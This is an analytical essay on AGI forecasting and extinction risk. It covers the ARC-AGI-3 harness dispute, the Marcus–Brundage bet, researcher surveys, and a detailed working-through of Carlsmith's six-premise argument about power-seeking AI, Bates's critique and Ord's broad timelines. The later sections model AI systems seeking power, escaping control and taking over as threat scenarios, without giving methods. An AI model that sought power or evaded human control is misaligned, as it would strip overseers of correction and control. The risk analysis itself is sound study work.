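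Giving 50 per cent to a claim one knows nothing about is sensible for a single yes-or-no question. Under the Brier rule of squared error, the penalty for a forecast of 50 per cent is never more than 0.25, while any other forecast risks a larger one. But the 50 per cent rule breaks down when there is a second question. Suppose the two claims are "AGI will exist by the end of 2027" and "AGI will exist by the end of 2031". Someone who knows nothing about either must give 50 per cent to both. The second is true whenever the first is, so equal probabilities imply that AGI has no chance of arriving from the start of 2028 to the end of 2031, a certainty that someone who knows nothing about the date cannot justify.

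We could try to repair the rule by listing all the outcomes and giving each the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The answer then depends on how we list them, which is the partition problem.

| How we divide the outcomes of AGI | Equal share for each | Resulting chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 1/2 | 50 per cent |
| Extinction; survival in a worse world; survival in a better world | 1/3 | 33 per cent |
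| Extinction; survival in a worse, a similar or a better world | 1/4 | 25 per cent |
| Deliberate extinction; extinction as a side effect; survival | 1/3 | 67 per cent |

If a list has m ways of dying and n ways of surviving, and each is treated as equally likely, the chance of extinction is m/(m + n), so whoever writes the list chooses the answer. One of these lists gives 33 per cent, which is also Alexander's estimate, though he says he reached his by thinking about the question a lot.

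This is the same fault he found in the story about gingerbread. A hundred harmless scenarios give 1 per cent and a plain yes-or-no gives 50, and we learn nothing about the aliens from either number. Alexander could reply that his rule only covers statements we know nothing about, and that we do know some things about AI. That is a fair defence, but then the rule never applies to AGI and can't support a high estimate of the risk.

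So ignorance by itself does not justify Cowen's calm, and it does not justify a high number.

### Doing things for the first time

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) raises a different problem for people who worry about superintelligent AI without a date. He compares asking what such an AI would do to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans might one day do to their anthills. He grants that it might kill us all and knows of no law of the universe that rules this out. But he argues that people could have said something similar about synthetic biology, social media or video games, and that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have condemned humanity to dwindle away through low birth rates. Yudkowsky and Soares's call to ensure that nobody ever builds such a machine reminds him of Gregory Benford's advice to "never do anything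 for the first time", which would have kept hunter-gatherers from ever planting a crop.

Smith's objection works against anyone who thinks a conceivable catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. It works less well against Russell's spaceship, because there the astronomers have seen something specific. People who worry about AGI have to say what they have seen that sets it apart from video games. They can point out that companies are openly trying to build machines that outperform people at most work, and that people have never had to live alongside anything smarter than themselves. People can argue about how much these facts prove, but the facts give a reason for singling out AI that doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive.

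How strong the case for concern must be depends on what action is proposed. Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, responded to the demand for a better case in a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution (2023). He agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish, as a credible scientific hypothesis, that AGI might have the wrong aims and seek power, because he thought most people who found this credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority. Justifying such research requires much less certainty about the danger than justifying the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

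## Can the claim that AGI is near be tested?

Katja Grace's advice to choose a measurable sign of AGI well in advance had something like a trial in 2026. In the spring the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the top models scored below 1 per cent, and that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, would count any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another. The rapid improvement Chollet had described came within about six months, but the test's builders declined to say that AGI had arrived.

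### One model, two scores

Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no instructions, so they have to explore each game, work out its goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore counts the actions a player needs and compares that number with the median among people who completed the same level.

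A language model needs a program, called a harness, to show it the state of the game and carry out its chosen action. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result.

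OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes testing GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed history. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

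Some researchers think the adapter inflates Astra's score, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank companies by the higher score. But the adapter may give the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That may be right, but it is a severe requirement, since a person who had to play entirely from her own notes would also do worse.

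With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which specialises in finding what AI can't do, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. That advantage lasted about six months, which gives some support to people who expect AGI soon.

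Still, ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a score close to the maximum would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

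This makes ARC-AGI-3 better at refuting the claim than at confirming it. The strength of a test result as evidence depends on the ratio

P(result | the system is AGI) / P(result | the system is not AGI)

Ordinary people can solve the games, so an AGI should almost certainly pass, and a failure is strong evidence against AGI. A pass is weaker evidence for AGI, because a system that was good at puzzles but hopeless at accounting might also pass. The test was therefore most useful in March, when Jensen Huang first announced AGI. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best score at the launch was 0.5 per cent. Even then, the harness caused some of the failure, so the result had to be interpreted carefully.

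### Turing's game, a cup of coffee and a job

Researchers have proposed many other tests, and the AGI Society compared them with Astra's record a week after the launch. It found no generally accepted empirical test among them. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It had no better evidence for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design.

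The older proposals also include the Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra has no body, so it can't attempt the Coffee Test unless someone connects it to a robot. The AGI Society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

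Astra has scores on many newer benchmarks, most of them reported by OpenAI. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer, and 41.4 on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark for AGI, and anyone who averages them has to decide how much skill in mathematics makes up for weakness with office software. We would expect a person who could solve nearly all those mathematics problems to manage routine computer work, but Astra's scores are uneven, so Brooks's warning about inferring one competence from another applies here too.

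The AGI Society cautions against counting several systems as one. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The result, if it survives independent checking, is relevant to how close OpenAI might be to AGI, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

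Experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop may be the nearest thing to Nilsson's test. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes these experiments, in which the managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and another called the AI Village, in which agents organise live events. The programme treats the gap between tidy tasks and messy ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. One café is a tiny sample, and its profits depend on its location as well as its manager. But comparing a few hundred such businesses with similar ones run by humans would give much more direct evidence on whether AI meets OpenAI's definition of AGI than another set of puzzles would.

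### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to set a fixed standard for AGI in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

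| | What AI has to do | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult |
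| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | The best people |
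| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | The best people |
| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The best people |
| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | The best people |

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of winning to justify the bet. But the bet isn't purely about money, since each man has promised to donate his stake to a charity of his own choice even if he wins. Brundage accepted the odds to show strong confidence, but he and Marcus warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

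AI could do all four ordinary tasks, both expert tasks and the mathematics and still be one short of the eight Brundage needs, so he can't win unless it also produces a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. A reader commenting on the bet thought that those three achievements verged on superintelligence, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Requiring one of them would be a strange standard for Shane Legg's minimal AGI, since most people will never write a Pulitzer-calibre novel. The bet would provide strong evidence of AGI if Brundage won, but only weak evidence that AI couldn't do most people's jobs if he lost.

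The mathematics task is also demanding because a system would have to succeed on every one of 20 papers from different areas. Marcus and Brundage proposed this test after an objection from the mathematician Daniel Litt. A system that converted each paper correctly with probability p would pass with probability p²⁰, so p would have to be about 96.6 per cent for the system to have an even chance of passing.

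After Astra's launch, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (*On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion). He is a party to the bet, but a panel of judges will decide it. The panel may count a task that nobody has bothered to attempt if it thinks AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

Some of the tasks look closer than Marcus's remark suggests. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence on the fourth task, though small puzzle games are far from "almost any" video game. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof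 stands, few people would deny that it is a discovery of the highest class. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether Alpoge's part was small enough to be "little" human involvement.

The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That weakness could decide the bet, because if AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight remaining tasks, including the scientific discovery.

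### The same researchers, asked two ways

A forecast can also test the claim, provided that the forecasters understand the question in the same way. A survey of 352 researchers by Grace and her colleagues shows how badly this condition can fail. The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do all human work differed by more than 75 years depending on whether the question was about every task or every occupation. Grace and her colleagues have since repeated the survey three times.

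| Survey taken | Every task, even odds by | Every occupation, even odds by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2137 | About 76 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the survey's 2026 edition, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers published it in September but had collected the answers in December 2024, before METR published its first time horizons. Although it is the latest edition, it is a poor guide to what researchers think after Astra.

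The gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that full automation also requires economic deployment. Some respondents may well have been thinking of deployment, but the question was when occupations could be automated, which doesn't require deployment. Portfolio says the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

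Even the earlier date is for a machine that beats people at every task, not for AGI as most of the speakers in this debate define it. Such a machine would be far more capable than the ordinary person in Legg's definition, and it would meet most definitions of ASI. A researcher could therefore expect minimal AGI in 2028 and still answer 2042 for the more capable machine.

Forecasts have moved earlier, although the dates themselves are less clear. In 2016 researchers expected machines that do every task in 45 years, or 2061, but by 2024 the expected wait was 18 years, or 2042. Most of that 19-year shift came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and nine in ten by 2075. Its sample and question were different, so the agreement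 with the 2042 forecast may be a coincidence.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. Those researchers know the most about unreleased systems and also have the most to gain from optimism about them.

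Respondents' answers about catastrophe hardly changed with the wording of the question. Asked the general version, they put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3 per cent on average. Pooling the answers to three versions gives an average of 18.2 per cent. But the median answer to the general question had doubled in a year, from 5 per cent to 10. Consistency across wordings doesn't make such estimates reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to them still apply.

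In a smaller, more recent poll, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five. In total, 66 per cent thought AGI was here or imminent, but 52.4 per cent said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These groups add up to 118.4 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of the researchers held both views, and most of those must expect the breakthrough very soon. With 103 respondents, a different sample could easily have moved any of these figures by several points.

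### Forecasts that events have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid asking vague questions of LEAP, its standing panel of experts. *Introducing LEAP* gives the example of asking panellists to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turning the most common answers into a question for the next round that events can settle. For AGI, the panellists forecast whether most of them will come to agree that it exists. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Together, the experts' two medians imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

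This sounds far more cautious than Legg, but the Institute's AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasts on Metaculus also vary with the definition. In July, its median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Headlines saying that experts expect AGI in 2028, 2032, 2042 or 2050 could all be accurate under different definitions.

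Forecasts of particular abilities have been wrong in both directions. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 were too cautious, though events with that probability happen about one time in 43. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar mistake with a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of Astra's test. Successive GPT models had scored zero, and the first models to do better stayed below 5 per cent, but later models scored far higher. Repeated scores of zero may mean only that a test can't yet detect the progress models are making.

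Other forecasters expected too much. Elon Musk said late in 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said AI was still "nowhere near" his standard for AGI. By Ramez Naam's comparison, the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that companies' AI systems can do reliably by more than a hundredfold. A factor of a hundred is 6.6 doublings, so even if the true length doubled every four months, it would take more than two years to reach the scenario's figure.

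Abilities can be forecast more carefully than this. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, including video games, personal logistics and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of achieving each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each harder one. One easier task is to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. If the probabilities are right, about five of the ten predictions should come true, since 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. Eight or nine successes would suggest that the probabilities were too low, and one or two would suggest that they were too high. Two AI models did much of the interim scoring in August, which is convenient but not ideal, because the predictions are about what AI models can do.

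None of these results shows whether a forecast of AGI was right. When the Metaculus date fell from 2049 to 2033, forecasters changed their minds, but no event showed that either date was wrong. Musk's forecast is a partial exception, because a very early date can be proved wrong under almost any definition of AGI. A date that is too late can be proved wrong only when AGI arrives and people recognise it. Until then, only people who overestimate AI will make visible mistakes about AGI.

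### What 2028 could settle

Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this forecast in a form that can be checked and gives reasons for scepticism. Recent AI results in mathematics make the forecast seem less implausible than it did. But it covers most disciplines, and in November the best models still failed to meet the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Unless that changes within months, the forecast will have been too early.

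| Version of the claim | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches Nobel winners in most disciplines (Anthropic) | Blind comparisons with leading researchers, field by field | Early 2027 |
| AI can do eight of the ten tasks (Brundage) | The judges' decision | Early 2028, or some months later |
| AI completes month-long software tasks half the time | METR's method, with enough long tasks that people have actually timed | During 2028 |
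| Minimal AGI exists (Legg) | A broad set of ordinary tasks, then months of searching for weak points | End of 2028 |
| AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 (Hassabis) | A test of whichever definition he now means | End of 2029 |
| AGI is less than five years away | Any fixed definition | Late 2031 |
| AGI has arrived (Huang) | Nothing, until he says what he means | No date |

Legg's row needs a qualification, because a test could show whether minimal AGI exists without showing whether his forecast was good. A 50 per cent forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not minimal AGI arrives in time, but we can still compare Legg with another forecaster. Suppose a sceptic gives minimal AGI a 5 per cent chance by the same date, and we start with equal confidence in both. If it arrives in time, our confidence in Legg should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. If it doesn't, our confidence in the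 sceptic should rise only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66 per cent. If 2028 passes without minimal AGI, that would therefore be modest evidence against Legg's view, and people who share it could reasonably go on expecting AGI in the early 2030s.

Greg Brockman's prediction can be tested with a poll, because it was about what most people will call AGI. Cybernews found that 22.3 per cent of researchers agreed with him a month after the launch. If a larger poll with the same definition finds a majority in 2028, he will have been right about how people use the word, though someone would still have to check whether the machines can do most paid work.

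## Does the risk argument depend on when AGI arrives?

If 2028 ends without anything most people would call AGI, those who fear extinction from AI will have to say how much less they fear it. The answer depends on how much of their argument rests on the date. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so anyone can change the date and recalculate the total probability. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, called his numbers unstable and subjective. He gave them because he thought a vague phrase like "significant risk" would be worse.

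### Six premises and one date

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They needn't be AGI. A system that was better than any general at military strategy might qualify even if it couldn't summarise a film. A system that did every office job would not qualify if it made no plans of its own.

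| | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, if the rows above are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build APS systems at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
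| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, but did not give new figures for the individual premises.

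The date matters most directly in the first premise. The other five multiply to 0.079, so

risk by 2070 = (chance that people can build APS systems by 2070) × 0.079

Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent gets a risk of 1.6 per cent. Someone who is certain, perhaps because she accepts Jensen Huang's claim that AGI is already here, gets 7.9 per cent. On Carlsmith's other numbers, complete certainty about the date adds less than three percentage points to his original estimate. It can't explain his revision either. Even with the one or two points he allows for disasters that don't fit the six premises, certainty about the first premise would have brought him to 9.9 per cent at most, so by 2022 he must have become more worried about something other than the date.

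Someone who gives APS systems only a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 may still think it 90 per cent likely that people will build them eventually. If the probabilities of the other five premises stay the same, her estimate of the total risk is 7.1 per cent, most of it after 2070. Carlsmith says that his main arguments don't need the systems to arrive in any particular period. He chose 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. Timing determines how much of the risk falls within a given period, but an argument that AGI is far away only postpones the risk. A critic has to challenge the other premises to show that the total risk is small.

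Those premises cover most of what Rodney Brooks called unknown. The second assumes that planning and strategic awareness are useful, or hard to avoid. Carlsmith left a 20 per cent chance that they aren't, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the same work. That chance looks smaller than it did in 2021, because companies now compete to sell agents. Setting the first two premises to 100 per cent gives an overall probability of 9.9 per cent. The third and fourth premises concern the systems' aims and how they respond to control, and the evidence on those has to be considered separately. The fifth depends partly on how fast the systems improve, since people would have more chances to correct a slow takeover than a fast one. Even the sixth assumes something about what the systems would value, because a future they controlled might conceivably be good.

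Brooks's complaint therefore weakens the argument more than doubts about the date do, but we can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the total probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

So far we have changed only the date. A later date could also make the third premise less likely, because researchers would have more time to learn how to build safe systems. The next table changes the figures for both premises and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the rest.

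| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build | APS systems 20% likely by 2070 | 65% likely | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 15.8% |

The largest figure is twenty times the smallest. The date accounts for a factor of five and the difficulty of safety for a factor of four, so if a long delay made safety much easier, the date would affect the risk through both factors. Whether a delay made safety easier would depend on how people used the extra years. The table also slightly exaggerates the risk from late arrivals, because Carlsmith's deadline applies to every premise. A system built in 2069 would count only if it took over the world within about a year.

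### Does uncertainty shrink the product?

Bates, a health economist, accepts Carlsmith's general structure but thinks people who use it overestimate the risk. Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent once AGI exists and said that an estimate below 3 per cent would be a major change. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to assume that AGI had already been invented and to give probabilities for six steps that roughly follow Carlsmith's. The result therefore does not depend on when AGI arrives. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 per cent, but Bates's headline figure, from the same answers, is 1.6 per cent.

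The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. Bates's model picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the picks together. It repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, while around one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. A single low pick makes the whole product low, and a high pick can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged.

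As a smaller example, suppose there are only two premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

| First premise | Second premise | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

In three of the four cases the risk is below 10 per cent, so we probably live in a fairly safe world. The ordinary average of the four risks is 25 per cent. Bates instead converts each risk into odds (81 per cent becomes 81 to 19), multiplies the four odds together and takes the fourth root. The result is the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to a probability of 12.5 per cent.

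The ordinary average is the right one for the overall chance of disaster. Imagine 400 civilisations, with 100 in each row of the table. One of the first hundred perishes, nine of the second, nine of the third and 81 of the fourth, which makes 100 out of 400, or 25 per cent. An insurer who charged them all for a risk of 12.5 per cent would go bankrupt. More generally, if A and B are the uncertain probabilities of two premises and they vary independently, then

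average of (A × B) = (average of A) × (average of B)

so uncertainty about the premises can't lower the total at all. In reply to a reader, Bates multiplied the ordinary averages of the survey answers and got about 9.7 per cent. The 18.7 had also come from geometric means, one for each step, which in that case pushed the figure up. Most of the fall to 1.6 is therefore a result of how Bates averaged. It also depends heavily on a few very low answers, since the headline rose to around 7 per cent once Bates removed the extremes.

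Each of the 5,000 simulated forecasters combines views from up to six respondents, so the case for using geometric means to pool different people's forecasts of the same event does not apply directly. Nearly all the real respondents put the total above 1.6 per cent.

Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between them, and Bates admits that the method fails if the premises are correlated. They may well be, because if it turns out to be hard to give a system the right aims, it may also be hard to contain a system that has the wrong ones. In the small example, if the two premises are always both 10 per cent or both 90 per cent, the risk is either 1 or 81 per cent, and the average rises from 25 to 41 per cent.

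Bates's claim that the spread matters for planning is stronger. If you buy a house in a district where one electrician did terrible work, you might estimate a 10 per cent chance of fire each year. But your house is really either very safe or very dangerous, depending on who wired it, so it makes sense to find out. Bates would therefore spend less on asking when AGI will arrive and more on asking whether alignment is easy. Carlsmith's numbers partly support this. Raising the probability of his third premise from 40 to 100 per cent would multiply the total by 2.5, while raising the first to 100 per cent would increase it by only about half.

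### Long chains and other routes

Carlsmith was more worried about an error in the opposite direction. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so the more premises an argument has, the less likely its conclusion will seem. If someone never gives any premise more than 90 per cent, her estimate for the conclusion can't exceed 53 per cent with six premises or 28 per cent with twelve, even if all the premises are obviously true. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

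It is also hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises are true. When we estimate the fourth premise, we are already supposing that people have strong reasons to build these systems, that safe ones are much harder to make, and that unsafe ones look good enough to release. In that world, precautions are probably already going badly, so serious damage should be more likely than it would seem to someone picturing today's world. Carlsmith tried to allow for this in his estimate of 65 per cent for the fourth premise.

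As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. They multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to his original answer. He also reversed the wording to estimate the chance that things would go well. These were weak tests, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Bates's survey provides a slightly better test, because respondents also estimated the whole risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 per cent, against 18.7 per cent for the product of the steps. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. Multiplying the steps gave a lower risk, as Carlsmith feared, but the gap is far too small to turn a negligible risk into a serious one. Direct estimates can also mislead, because people may not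 consider all the steps at which somebody could intervene.

A chain of premises also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound even for takeovers by AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe altogether, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. If his route has a 5 per cent chance and two independent ones have chances of 2 and 1 per cent, the combined risk is

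1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 7.8 per cent

The figures for the extra routes are only illustrations. Anyone can invent more ways to die as easily as Scott Alexander invented harmless motives for aliens, so each one needs its own evidence before it adds to the total risk.

Bates objects that the model treats AGI as a single event. People who contain one system may fail to contain the next. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. An earlier arrival would leave time for more such systems before 2070, so the date would affect the risk in this way too. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. Engineers learn from failures, which lowers the risk for later systems, but companies might also copy the same hidden flaw into all of them.

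Carlsmith also had two general doubts, both of which should lower the estimate. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to account for both doubts in his numbers, but nobody else can tell how well he succeeded.

### What the date does change

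Someone who accepts a risk of a few per cent still has to decide what to do this year, and that decision depends heavily on when AGI will arrive. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, that people should plan for a wide range of dates. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent range is three to a hundred years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years.

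Part of Ord's reason is that well-informed people disagree, and none of them has good grounds for assuming that she knows better than all the others. Forecasters' estimates also cover a wider range of years than the headlines suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord worries that if people hear only one year and it passes without such AI, they will conclude that the danger was imaginary.

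Ord warns politicians against two ways of misusing the uncertainty. The first is to hear that AGI could come next year or in twenty years and pick the date that suits them, because experts consider it credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree, but by then, as Yudkowsky also warned, it may be too late for anything but crude responses.

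Ord wants governments to put somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival of AGI than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on early dates and neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he expects to take about five years to have an effect. He estimates a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still worth 2.4 times as much. With a median about four years away, like Kokotajlo's, the book would keep a little less than half its value and still be worth more than the quick project, though by a much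 smaller margin. Ord adds that few people work on AI safety now, so immediate work on it may be worth more than the same work later. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for these considerations.

Many people could use this sort of calculation to choose a career, but it depends on how likely AGI is to arrive at each date. Knowing only that AGI is 65 per cent likely by 2070 wouldn't help much, because all of that probability could fall in 2029 or between 2060 and 2070.

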